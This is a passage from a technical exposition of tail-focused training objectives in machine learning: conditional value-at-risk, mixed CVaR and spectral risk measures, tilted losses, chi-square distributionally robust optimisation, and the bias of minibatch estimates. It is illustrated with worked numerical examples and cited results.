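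The shift matters because surrogate losses also penalise correct classifications. Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.1 on each of 1,000 typical examples and 0.5 on each of ten rare ones, all classified correctly. A change in the parameters would lower each typical loss to 0.05 and raise each rare one to 3, misclassifying the rare examples. The total loss would fall by 50 on the typical examples and rise by 25 on the rare ones, so the change would reduce the average loss. With λ = 0.3, the typical examples contribute zero both before and after the change, so the higher losses on the rare examples would increase the objective. This λ is an optimal threshold for k = 10 in both cases.

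The hinge loss is max(1 − m, 0), where $m$ is the margin, which is positive for a correct classification and grows with confidence. Subtracting λ and cutting off at zero gives max(1 − λ − m, 0), so the shift changes the margin required for zero loss from 1 to 1 − λ. At k = n the method is the standard support vector machine. Under a particular penalty strength and a bound on the size of the inputs, it becomes the ν-support vector machine with ν = k/n, and k is then an upper limit on the number of training examples that fall short of the required margin.

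### What the 2017 experiments found

Fan and colleagues first trained linear classifiers on six synthetic datasets of 200 points each. The table gives the values of k that worked well.

| Synthetic data | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separable classes | any k | any k |
| One outlier | 3 or more | 3 or more |
| Separable, with a small cluster apart from its class | 1–18 | 1–50 |
| Several clusters, with outliers | 4–24 | 3–62 |
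| Separable, with one class much smaller | 1–25 | 1–135 |
| One class much smaller, with an outlier | 2–12 | 3–59 |

Without outliers, the maximum (k = 1) did well. The average (k = 200) failed on every dataset with a small cluster or class, and with the logistic loss it misclassified the entire small class in the fifth dataset. With outliers, k = 1 did poorly, but averaging the largest few per cent of the losses was enough to restore good performance. The range of k that works well is wider for the hinge loss, probably because that loss is already zero for examples with a large margin.

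They then tested linear classifiers on eight public datasets, choosing k and the penalty strength on validation data and averaging over ten random splits. The table gives error rates in per cent for five datasets and the mean of all eight.

| Dataset | Logistic, maximum | Logistic, average | Logistic, chosen k | Hinge, average | Hinge, chosen k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 22.41 | 20.46 | 16.76 | 18.61 | 17.04 |
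| Australian | 19.88 | 14.27 | 11.70 | 14.74 | 12.51 |
| German | 28.24 | 25.36 | 23.28 | 24.16 | 23.80 |
| Phoneme | 28.67 | 25.50 | 24.17 | 22.88 | 22.88 |
| Spambase | 21.30 | 8.36 | 8.36 | 7.40 | 7.40 |
| Mean of eight | 27.30 | 21.83 | 20.31 | 20.93 | 20.26 |

Training on the maximum loss did worse than training on the average loss on all eight datasets. A chosen k improved on the average by 1.5 points with the logistic loss and by 0.7 with the hinge loss, so part of the benefit of tail training here could have come from switching to the hinge loss. The search for k also included k = n, which is the average loss, so the chosen k was unlikely to do much worse than the average. On four regression datasets the gains were negligible. On Housing, for example, the root mean squared error fell from 0.1065 to 0.1050, while results varied by about 0.013 between splits. The datasets are small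 and the models linear, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### How small the tail can be

Fan and colleagues also proved a result about how small k/n can be before training goes wrong, assuming unlimited data and a free choice of prediction function. The best possible classifier picks the more probable class for every input. If the labels are partly random, it still makes some errors, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. An objective is calibrated if minimising it gives a classifier that agrees with the best possible one.

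The theorem assumes a convex surrogate loss that is decreasing at a margin of zero and scaled to equal 1 there. CVaR training is calibrated if k/n exceeds the optimal surrogate risk, which is the lowest average surrogate loss that any function can achieve. If the loss also decreases everywhere, training can be calibrated only if k/n is at least the Bayes error, leaving aside inputs whose two classes are equally likely.

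Both parts come from a comparison with a model that outputs zero for every input. All its losses are 1, so its CVaR is 1.

1. If k/n exceeds the optimal surrogate risk, some function has an average loss below k/n. Its CVaR is at most that average divided by k/n, which is below 1. The threshold never exceeds CVaR, so at the optimum it is below 1 too. The shifted loss therefore still slopes downwards at zero, and a standard theorem for such losses gives calibration.
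2. If k/n is below the Bayes error, consider any function that agrees with the best classifier. Its errors all have losses above 1 and make up more than k/n of the data, so its CVaR is above 1. The model that always outputs zero does better, and minimising CVaR cannot lead to the best classifier.

Suppose every input has a clear true class, but 10% of the labels are flipped at random, so the Bayes error is 0.10. With the hinge loss, the best function outputs a margin of 1 towards the true class. Its loss is 0 on correct labels and 2 on flipped ones, so the optimal surrogate risk is 0.20. The theorem guarantees calibration for tail shares above 0.20 and rules it out for tail shares below 0.10.

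This case is simple enough to solve exactly, including the range between the two limits. The last column gives the probability that a classifier trained with the logistic loss assigns to the true class.

| Tail share | Hinge CVaR, best classifier | Hinge CVaR, output of zero | Logistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 1.33 | 1 | 50% |
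| 0.05 | 2.00 | 1 | 50% |

Flipped labels have the highest losses under a good classifier, so they enter the tail first. They are 10% of all the data, 20% of the worst half and 40% of the worst quarter. At a tail share of 0.2 they make up half of the tail, so the correct labels no longer outweigh them. Below 0.2, the best strategy is to output zero everywhere, which doesn't distinguish the classes. With uniform label noise, the tail share therefore has to be more than twice the noise rate. For the logistic loss, the theorem's guarantee holds only from a tail share of about 0.47, which is conservative, since training here works down to 0.20. As the tail share shrinks, the confidence of the predictions suffers much earlier than their accuracy.

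The maximal loss is the case k = 1, so k/n approaches zero as the dataset grows. By this theorem, it can be calibrated only if the unavoidable error is also close to zero, as in the cleaned face data. A larger tail helps, but Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022) point out in their survey *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* that it only reduces the influence of outliers and cannot remove it.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

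The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) examines the same trade-off by applying CVaR to the possible small changes to each input. As the tail share shrank, accuracy on adversarially altered images rose and accuracy on unaltered images fell. This matches the expected pattern, although the tail there consists of changes to an input rather than training examples.

For language models, the evidence on emphasising high-loss examples is mixed. *DataFlex* (2026) reports that Sow and colleagues improved both convergence and overall performance by giving such examples larger weights. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) recommends giving larger weights to low-loss examples when fine-tuning a trained model, so that it keeps what it has learned. The two goals differ, so both findings may be right. *DomainPilot* (2026) objects more generally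 that a high loss on one text can reflect novelty, noise, a difficult domain or the instability of losses on short texts, and only some of these causes justify training on it more.

One response is to rank the data by something other than the raw loss. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) considers data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It splits the prediction error into a part explained by the environment and a remainder, then applies CVaR to the square of the first part and averages the square of the second. An environment can enter the tail if its predictions are consistently too high or too low, but it gets no extra weight just for having noisy outcomes.

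## Mixing several tail averages into one objective

A single CVaR weights every example in its tail equally and ignores the rest. *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses* (Holland and Haress, 2021) describes this as a very restrictive way to express what a designer wants. A weighted average of CVaRs at several tail shares can put the most weight on the worst example, less on the moderately bad ones and a little on all the others.

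### Definition

Choose tail shares $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ and mixture weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ that are non-negative and sum to one. The mixed CVaR is

$$M(w)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_j\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_j}(w).$$

Rockafellar and colleagues defined it in 2006 for gains, where CVaR is minus the average of the lowest alpha share of outcomes. Replacing each gain by minus a loss gives the formula above, with the same tail shares and mixture weights. They also allow a continuous mixture,

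$$M(w)=\int \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(w)\,d\lambda(\alpha),$$

where $\lambda$ is a probability distribution over tail shares. The mixture may include the average loss, at alpha = 1, and the maximal loss, as the limit at alpha = 0. Rockafellar and colleagues admit the maximum only when there are finitely many outcomes, since otherwise it can be infinite. A training set always meets that condition.

For example, the objective could weight the average loss by 0.5, the CVaR at alpha = 0.5 by 0.3, and the CVaR at alpha = 0.1 by 0.2. Its value on the ten losses is then 2.246.

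| Component | Its value | Mixture weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.3 | 0.546 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.1 | 6.00 | 0.2 | 1.200 |
| Mixed CVaR | | 1.0 | 2.246 |

A tail's mixture weight is a poor measure of its influence. The smallest tail here has a fifth of the mixture weight but contributes more than half of the total.

A mixed CVaR lies between the average and the maximal loss because each of its components does. It exceeds the average loss if any mixture weight is on a tail share below 1, unless all the losses are equal. Moving mixture weight from a larger tail to a smaller one never lowers the mixed CVaR.

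The mixture is also coherent. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, calls the proof elementary, since it only involves multiplying each component's inequality by its mixture weight and adding the results. Monotonicity, scaling and subadditivity require only non-negative mixture weights. The translation axiom also requires the weights to sum to one, so that adding a constant $c$ to every loss adds exactly $c$ to the mixture. The same argument shows that the mixture is convex in the parameters whenever the individual losses are.

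### Rank weights

Call the worst example rank 1, the next-worst rank 2, and so on. If $\alpha_j n$ is whole, the CVaR at tail share $\alpha_j$ gives a weight of $1/(\alpha_j n)$ to each example in its tail. The mixture multiplies this by $\lambda_j$, so the example at rank $k$ has the total weight

$$r_k=\sum_{j:\ \alpha_j n\,\ge\,k}\frac{\lambda_j}{\alpha_j n}.$$

An example's weight is a sum over the tails that contain it. Each smaller tail lies inside the larger ones, so a lower-ranked example is never in more tails than a higher-ranked one. Going down the ranking, the weights therefore drop at the edge of each tail and stay constant between edges.

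| Rank | Losses | From the average | From alpha = 0.5 | From alpha = 0.1 | Rank weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 2–5 | 1.4, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 6–10 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Multiplying each loss by its rank weight gives 1.86 from the worst example, 0.341 from the next four together and 0.045 from the last five together, which again totals 2.246. When no two losses tie at the edge of a tail, the gradient of the mixture is the sum of the examples' gradients, each multiplied by its rank weight. The worst example counts about three times as much as in ordinary training, and each of the best five counts half as much.

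### From rank weights back to a mixture

Every mixed CVaR has rank weights that never rise as the loss falls. The converse also holds. Take any non-negative weights $r_1\ge r_2\ge\dots\ge r_n$ that sum to one, and set $r_{n+1}=0$. The weighted sum of the sorted losses, $\sum_k r_k\,\ell_{(k)}$, is then a mixed CVaR, with mixture weight

$$\lambda_k=k\,(r_k-r_{k+1})$$

on the average of the worst $k$ losses, which is the CVaR at tail share $k/n$.

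To prove this, note first that no $\lambda_k$ is negative, because the rank weights never rise. The example at rank $i$ belongs to the worst-$k$ average for every $k\ge i$, and each of those averages gives it a weight of $\lambda_k/k=r_k-r_{k+1}$. Its total weight is

$$(r_i-r_{i+1})+(r_{i+1}-r_{i+2})+\dots+(r_n-0)=r_i,$$

as required. Each worst-$k$ average spreads a total weight of one over its examples, so the mixture weights have the same sum as the rank weights, which is one.

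There is only one such mixture. The examples at ranks $k$ and $k+1$ belong to the same tails, except that only the first is in the worst-$k$ tail, so the gap between their rank weights must equal $\lambda_k/k$. In the example above, the gaps are 0.20 after rank 1, 0.06 after rank 5 and 0.05 after rank 10. Multiplying them by 1, 5 and 10 recovers the mixture weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

The result applies even to objectives that do not look like CVaR. Suppose a training procedure draws two of the ten examples at random, with replacement, and uses the larger of their losses. The larger loss comes from the worst example with probability 0.19, from the next with probability 0.17, and so on down to 0.01. The expected value of the larger loss is therefore a mixed CVaR, with mixture weight $0.02k$ on the worst-$k$ average for each $k$ from 1 to 9 and 0.1 on the average of all ten. On the ten losses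 it equals 1.66.

The mixture is unique only if each tail contains a whole number of examples. On any ten losses, the CVaR at alpha = 0.25 gives the three largest losses weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The formula writes these weights as 0.4 of the CVaR at alpha = 0.2 plus 0.6 of the CVaR at alpha = 0.3, so two different mixtures give the same objective. They differ at $n=100$, where the CVaR at 0.25 weights the worst 25 examples equally, while the other mixture gives less weight to ranks 21 to 30 than to the worst 20.

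### Spectral risk measures

Acerbi reached the same class of objectives from the side of the weights. Write $T_u$ for the threshold at tail share $u$. With losses instead of gains, a spectral risk measure is

$$\int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,T_u\,du,$$

where the function $\varphi$, the risk spectrum, assigns a weight to each level of the loss distribution from the worst ($u=0$) to the best ($u=1$). Acerbi proved that this is coherent if and only if $\varphi$ is non-negative, never rises with $u$ and integrates to one. The same conditions apply to the rank weights of a finite sample of any size.

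The "only if" part has a short proof on a finite sample. Suppose $r_{k+1}>r_k$ for some $k$. Let the losses $a$ be 1 on examples 1 to $k$ and 0 elsewhere. Let $b$ be the same, except that example $k+1$ takes the place of example $k$. Both lists have $k$ ones, so both have the objective value $r_1+\dots+r_k$. The list $a+b$ has $k-1$ twos and two ones, so its objective value exceeds the sum of their separate values by $r_{k+1}-r_k$, which violates subadditivity. Acerbi's proof swaps two outcomes in the same way.

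For a mixture over a continuous range of tail shares, the staircase rule becomes

$$\varphi(u)=\int_{[u,1]}\frac{1}{\alpha}\,d\lambda(\alpha).$$

Rockafellar and colleagues prove this correspondence and its converse, in which $d\lambda(\alpha)=-\alpha\,d\varphi(\alpha)$. Their remark on finite mixtures omits the division by alpha in their general formula. Without that division, the weights in the example above would total 0.67 instead of 1.

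Spreading the mixture weight evenly over all tail shares from 0 to 1 gives $\varphi(u)=\ln(1/u)$. The weight on the example at rank $k$ is the integral of $\varphi$ from $(k-1)/n$ to $k/n$. On the ten losses, the worst example has 33% of the weight and the best has 0.5%, and the objective equals 2.48. The weights on the examples are far from even because the worst examples belong to nearly every tail.

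### Kusuoka's theorem

Some coherent objectives are not mixed CVaRs. For example, the larger of two different mixed CVaRs is coherent, but which one is larger can depend on the losses, so this objective generally has no fixed rank weights. A theorem Kusuoka published in 2001 covers these cases too. *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (Pichler and Shapiro, 2012) studies a form of the theorem in which every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses is the largest value over some set of mixed CVaRs.

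For $n$ equally weighted examples, the argument takes three steps.

1. A coherent objective is the maximum of a weighted loss over some set of permitted weights on the examples. This is a general form of the weight-cap formula for CVaR.
2. If the objective depends only on the distribution, exchanging the losses of two examples cannot change it. The set can therefore include every reordering of each of its members.
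3. Among the reorderings of a given set of weights, the one with the largest weighted loss puts the largest weight on the largest loss, the next-largest on the next, and so on. Those are rank weights that never rise, so the weighted loss is a mixed CVaR.

A single mixed CVaR is the special case in which one set of rank weights is enough. If two lists of losses $a$ and $b$ rank the examples identically, the same weights apply to $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, so the value for the sum is the sum of the values. This property is called comonotonic additivity. A coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses has this property if and only if it is a single mixed CVaR.

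Pichler and Shapiro show that the theorem can fail when examples have unequal weights, as they may in survey data. In a small case of their counterexample, two examples have weights 1/3 and 2/3, and the objective is the loss on the lighter one. This objective satisfies all four axioms. It also depends only on the distribution, because the distribution determines which loss has probability 1/3. But if the lighter example has loss 0 and the heavier has loss 1, the objective is 0 while the average loss is 2/3. No mixed CVaR can be below the average, so no set of them can reproduce this objective.

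### One threshold for each tail

The threshold formula extends to mixtures directly. Each component brings its own trial threshold $t_j$, and training minimises over all of them together with the parameters:

$$\min_{w,\,t_1,\dots,t_m}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_j\left[t_j+\frac{1}{\alpha_j n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i(w)-t_j,\,0)\right].$$

Each threshold appears in only one bracket, so minimizing over $t_j$ turns that bracket into the CVaR at $\alpha_j$. If the losses are convex in the parameters $w$, the whole expression is jointly convex in $w$ and the thresholds. The average loss needs no threshold, so its bracket can be the mean.

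In the example, any threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 is optimal for alpha = 0.5 and any from 1.4 to 6.0 for alpha = 0.1. With thresholds of 0.4 and 1.4, the three parts are

$$0.5\times 1.0+0.3\left[0.4+\tfrac{7.1}{5}\right]+0.2\left[1.4+4.6\right]=2.246.$$

With the thresholds fixed, the objective is, apart from a constant, the average of a piecewise-linear function of each example's loss. The function has slope 0.5 for losses up to 0.4, slope 1.1 from 0.4 to 1.4 and slope 3.1 beyond that. These slopes are ten times the rank weights. As the model changes, minimising over the thresholds moves the bends so that the right share of examples stays above each one. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses a function of this kind for reinforcement learning and alternates between training with the function fixed and updating it.

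A single CVaR has only two levels of weight, so one threshold is enough to separate the examples. Acerbi and Simonetti (2002), in *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk*, prove that a general set of rank weights needs one threshold for each place where the weights drop, not counting the drop to zero after the last example. If all $n$ rank weights differ, the objective needs $n-1$ thresholds and about $n^2$ terms. For a dataset of 60,000 examples, that is 3.6 billion terms, compared with 120,000 for the two-threshold example. For a continuous mixture, the thresholds become a function of the tail share, as in Zhou and Yuan (2026), *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures*.

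The thresholds matter most for linear programming, which cannot sort losses that depend on the unknown parameters. A gradient method can instead compute all the losses at each step, sort them and apply the rank weights, however many levels there are. As with a single CVaR, this needs the whole dataset at every step.

Holland and Haress avoid that by estimating the loss distribution from a separate sample and using the estimate to look up the weight for each new loss. In their experiments, this method achieved a low spectral risk efficiently and misclassified fewer examples than average-loss training on several benchmark datasets. Their theory assumes that the risk spectrum has no jumps, so it excludes CVaR, as they note, and by the same reasoning every finite mixture with a tail share strictly between 0 and 1.

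### The mean-CVaR mix

The simplest mixture that keeps every example in play combines the average loss with one CVaR. Let $s$ be the mixture weight on the CVaR:

$$(1-s)\times\text{average loss}+s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(w).$$

The average loss is a CVaR whose tail is the whole dataset, so every example has a weight of at least $(1-s)/n$, even if a change in the ranking moves it out of the smaller tail. With $s=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the two worst of the ten examples each have weight 0.30 and the other eight each have 0.05, which gives the value of 2.35 reported earlier.

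*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the same floor from the worst-case view. The mix is the largest weighted loss over all weights $q$ that sum to one and satisfy

$$\frac{1-s}{n}\ \le\ q_i\ \le\ \frac{1-s}{n}+\frac{s}{\alpha n}.$$

CVaR alone has only the upper limit, so its worst case can drop most of the data. In the mix, the worst-case distribution must give every example at least a fraction $1-s$ of its original weight. Including the average in the objective of the earlier curve-fitting experiment would have given the examples outside the tail a fraction $1-s$ of their usual weight, but the experiment does not show how large that fraction must be to keep their errors from growing.

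Only the average can keep every example's weight above zero. By the formula for the converse, the mixture weight on the average is $n$ times the smallest rank weight, so the smallest rank weight is zero exactly when the average has no weight in the mixture. Without the average, adding tails such as 0.2 and 0.5 makes the staircase of weights finer but leaves the best half of the examples with no weight.

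The value of $s$ also sets an exchange rate. Compare the model that minimises the mix with any other model, such as the one from average-loss training. Since the mix is no larger for the first model,

$$\text{increase in average loss}\ \le\ \frac{s}{1-s}\times\text{reduction in CVaR}.$$

At $s=0.5$, training raises the average loss by at most one unit for each unit by which it lowers CVaR. At $s=0.2$, the limit is a quarter of a unit. Both limits hold for any set of models, including neural networks, as long as the optimiser finds the true minimum of the mix on the training data.

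Acerbi and Simonetti obtain the same mix from a portfolio problem, in which an investor wants a low CVaR and a high expected return. They show that minimising the mix with different weights gives the best trade-offs between the two. In training, one could therefore either limit the average loss and minimise CVaR, or choose $s$ and minimise the mix.

The equivalence relies on convexity. Suppose the only available models are these three:

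| Model | Average loss | CVaR | Mix, s = 0.4 | Mix, s = 0.5 | Mix, s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 2.80 |
| E | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.48 | 2.60 | 2.72 |
| F | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.60 | 2.50 | 2.40 |

Model E is the best choice for a designer who can accept an average loss of up to 2, but no value of $s$ selects it, because the model that minimises the mix switches directly from D to F at $s=0.5$. With a non-convex model class, limiting the average loss can therefore select compromises that minimising the mix cannot.

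### Choosing the mixture

Acerbi found no purely financial reason to prefer one admissible spectrum to another and left the choice to the investor's attitude to risk. In training, the choice likewise depends on how much the designer cares about bad losses of different sizes. Choosing the rank weights is probably easier than choosing the mixture directly, since the weights show how much each example contributes. The converse then gives the corresponding mixture.

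Zhou and Yuan found a statistical reason to mix. When portfolio returns follow a broad family of bell-shaped distributions that includes the normal and the heavier-tailed Student's t, every spectral risk measure has the same best portfolio for a fixed expected return. But with finite data, the estimated portfolios vary from sample to sample by an amount that depends on the measure, so one can choose the spectrum purely for accuracy. They prove that the most accurate choice spreads its mixture weight continuously over a range of tail shares, so a single CVaR is generally inefficient. They also show how to estimate that choice from the same data without losing accuracy in large samples.

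The result requires all the objectives to have the same target. For most models, changing the tail share changes which parameters are best even with unlimited data, so the mixture cannot be chosen on sampling accuracy alone. Still, the result suggests that concentrating on one tail share reduces statistical accuracy, because examples outside the tail also carry information.

### Quantiles, tilted losses and chi-square balls

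Several other objectives emphasise high losses, and the converse helps show how they differ from a mixture. The table shows four of them applied to the ten losses, first as given and then with the worst loss changed from 6.0 to 2.0 or 60. The weights in the table are those in the gradient.

| Objective | Value | Weight on the worst example, if its loss is 2.0 | If 6.0 | If 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
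| Mixed CVaR from the example | 2.246 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Threshold, alpha = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chi-square DRO, radius 0.5 | 2.71 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Tilted loss, tilt 1 | 3.73 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The threshold at alpha = 0.2 is a single quantile, the third-worst loss, so its rank weights are 0, 0, 1 and then zeros. The weights rise between ranks 2 and 3, which no mixed CVaR allows. Acerbi describes the quantile's spectrum, a single spike, as about as far from a decreasing function as one can imagine. Applying the formula gives a mixture weight of 3 on the worst-three average and −2 on the worst-two average, and 3 × 2.733 − 2 × 3.7 = 0.8. The negative term decreases as the worst two losses increase, which is why the threshold is neither subadditive nor convex.

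**The tilted loss.** Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study the objective

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\tau\,\ell_i(w)}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the tilt. It approaches the average loss as the tilt goes to zero and the maximal loss as the tilt goes to infinity, so it spans the same range as CVaR. It also needs no sorting or thresholds, and it has a gradient everywhere if the individual losses do. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, training took two to three times as long as ordinary training at most.

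The weight on each example is proportional to $e^{\tau\ell_i}$, so it depends on the gaps between the losses as well as their order. At tilt 1, the worst of the ten examples has 96% of the gradient weight and the next-worst has 1%. If the worst loss were 2.0 instead of 6.0, its weight would be 32%. A tilt that gives sensible weights early in training may therefore give quite different ones later as the losses change, whereas the weight a mixture gives to each rank stays fixed.

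The tilted loss also fails the scaling axiom. Doubling all ten losses raises it from 3.73 to 9.70, more than twice as much, so measuring cross-entropy in bits instead of natural logarithms changes the best parameters unless the tilt changes too. Doubling the losses is the same as adding the list to itself, so the tilted loss also fails subadditivity. It remains convex for a positive tilt, and Löhr and colleagues place it, under the name entropic risk used in finance, in a wider family of convex risk measures that includes the coherent ones.

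There is still a link to mixtures. For a positive tilt, Li and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_q\left\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i(w)-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\right\},$$

where the weights $q$ are non-negative and sum to one. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, a measure of how uneven $q$ is. Reordering $q$ leaves this penalty unchanged, so the best $q$ follows the order of the losses, and the first sum is then a mixed CVaR. The tilted loss is thus the best value of a mixed CVaR minus a penalty for uneven weights. On the ten losses at tilt 1, these two parts are 5.80 and 2.07. A negative tilt does something that no mixture can, as it gives high-loss examples less weight than the others.

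**Chi-square DRO.** This form of distributionally robust optimisation replaces the penalty with a hard limit. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, maximise the weighted loss over all distributions within a given divergence of the training data. For the chi-square divergence with radius $\rho$, the non-negative weights must sum to one and satisfy

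$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(nq_i-1)^2\le\rho.$$

Their dual form resembles the threshold formula for CVaR, with a root mean square in place of the mean excess:

$$\min_t\left\{t+\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i(w)-t,\,0)^2}\right\}.$$

On the ten losses with $\rho=0.5$, the best $t$ is −0.71, which is below every loss, so every example gets some weight. The objective is then the average loss plus one standard deviation, 1.00 + 1.71 = 2.71. In general, the standard deviation is multiplied by $\sqrt{2\rho}$. Once $\rho$ exceeds about 1.8, $t$ rises above the smallest losses and those examples get no weight. At $\rho=4.5$, the objective reaches the largest loss.

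Unlike the average plus a standard deviation, chi-square DRO is always monotone, because its weights cannot be negative. In the earlier example, where one of ten equal losses falls from 1 to 0, it gives the improved loss no weight and stays at 1.

Chi-square DRO is coherent and depends only on the distribution of losses, so by Kusuoka's theorem it is a worst case over mixed CVaRs. Duchi and Namkoong point this out for all objectives of the kind they study. The worst mixture depends on the losses, and the converse gives a way to calculate it. For the ten losses, the worst mixture puts 47% of its weight on the average loss, 27% on the maximum and 26% on tails in between. With a worst loss of 2.0 instead of 6.0, these weights are 17%, 10% and 73%, respectively.

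A designer who fixes a mixed CVaR decides how much each rank counts. With chi-square DRO, the designer chooses only a radius, and the mixture changes as the model trains. Duchi and Namkoong say that it is hard to connect a given radius precisely to the size of the subpopulations it protects. Levy and colleagues use the link to mixtures to turn error bounds for CVaR into bounds for chi-square DRO. Their proof starts from the fact that the threshold is the derivative of alpha times CVaR.

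## Training with small batches

Computing the exact gradient of a CVaR or mixed CVaR takes a pass over the whole dataset at every step, but models usually train on small random batches of perhaps 64 or a few hundred examples. Small batches work for the average loss because the mean gradient of a random batch equals, on average, the gradient over the whole dataset. CVaR lacks this property because the CVaR of a random batch is, on average, lower than the CVaR of the whole dataset.

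### Why a batch underestimates the tail

Suppose we draw batches from the ten losses at random, with replacement, and compute each batch's CVaR at alpha = 0.2. The table gives the average over all possible batches.

| Batch size | Average batch CVaR |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 3.02 |
| 10 | 3.33 |
| Whole dataset | 3.70 |

A batch of five has one example in its tail, so its CVaR is its largest loss. About 59% of such batches do not contain the loss of 6.0. Others contain it two or three times, but their CVaR is still 6.0, so they cannot make up for the batches without it.

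The threshold formula shows that this happens with any losses. For a fixed threshold, the expression is an ordinary average over examples, so its batch values average to the full value. But each batch's CVaR uses the threshold that minimizes the expression on that batch, so it is no higher than the batch's value at the full dataset's threshold. The average of the batch CVaRs therefore cannot exceed the full CVaR.

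Levy and colleagues prove this and also limit the size of the gap. If all losses lie between 0 and $B$ and the batch has $b$ examples, then up to a constant factor

$$0\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\text{average batch CVaR}\ \lesssim\ B\,\min\left\{1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha b}}\right\}.$$

A batch contains $\alpha b$ tail examples on average, so halving the bound takes a batch four times as large. No better bound of this kind is possible without further assumptions, because losses that take only two values can reach it. If the quantiles of the losses change smoothly, the gap shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/b$.

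For a mixed CVaR, the bound is the average of the component bounds, weighted by the mixture weights. The average loss contributes nothing because its batch estimate is unbiased. The earlier mixture puts weight 0.5 on the average loss, 0.3 on the CVaR at alpha = 0.5 and 0.2 on the CVaR at alpha = 0.1. With batches of 64, its bound is about $0.13B$, compared with $0.40B$ for the CVaR at 0.1 alone. Both figures leave out the same constant.

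*Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) gives a different bound on the bias for arbitrary rank weights. The bound is proportional to the largest gap between the risk spectrum and a flat one, and to the fraction of the dataset missing from the batch. It also shows that moving the rank weights closer to equality reduces the bias. On large datasets, though, the bound hardly improves with batch size, because batches of 64 and 640 both leave out nearly all the data.

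### The objective that batches minimise

Training on batch CVaRs follows correct gradients of a slightly different objective, the average batch CVaR. This objective is a mixed CVaR of the full dataset, like the larger of two random losses in the earlier example.

With alpha = 0.01 and batches of 64, the worst 1% of a batch is 0.64 of an example, so the batch CVaR is the batch maximum. Lowering alpha further would change nothing. The probability that a batch includes at least one example from the worst 1% of the data is $1-0.99^{64}$, or 47%, and for the worst 5% it is $1-0.95^{64}$, or 96%. These are also the shares of the total example weight that the objective gives to each group, whereas true CVaR at 0.01 would give all its weight to the worst 1%.

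If the second-worst example in a batch lies at the edge of the worst 3% of the dataset, the worst example is equally likely to be any example from that 3%, so its expected loss is the CVaR at alpha = 0.03. The position of the second-worst example varies from batch to batch, and averaging over its possible positions gives a mixed CVaR. With batches of 64, the mean tail share in this mixture is 2/65, or 3.1%, and only 13% of the weight is on tail shares of 1% or less.

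The size of the error depends on how quickly the losses grow in the tail. For exponentially distributed losses with mean 1, the CVaR at 0.01 is 5.61, while the expected maximum of 64 draws is 4.74. This equals the CVaR at about 0.024. Mehta and colleagues list the expected maximum of $r$ draws as a spectral risk called the extremile, so training on the largest loss in each batch of 64 minimises the extremile with $r=64$.

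The same argument applies to any rule that averages the $k$ largest losses in a batch of $b$, assuming the dataset is large enough that ties and repeated draws don't matter. Given the example ranked $k+1$, the $k$ examples above it are random draws from the part of the dataset with larger losses, so the expected value of their average loss is the CVaR for that tail. The tail's share of the dataset varies from batch to batch, following a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $b-k$, so the objective is a mixed CVaR with tail shares distributed the same way. The mean tail share is $(k+1)/(b+1)$, which is above $k/b$ unless the rule averages the whole batch.

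For an intended tail share of 10%, larger batches bring the mixture closer to the single CVaR:

| Batch size | Losses averaged | Mean tail share in the mixture | Example weight on the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 18.2% | 65% |
| 100 | 10 | 10.9% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.1% | 96% |

If the worst 10% of the losses all equal 1 and the rest equal 0, the bias equals the missing weight, which is 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04 in the three rows. It falls by a factor of roughly the square root of ten from one row to the next, as in the bound of Levy and colleagues.

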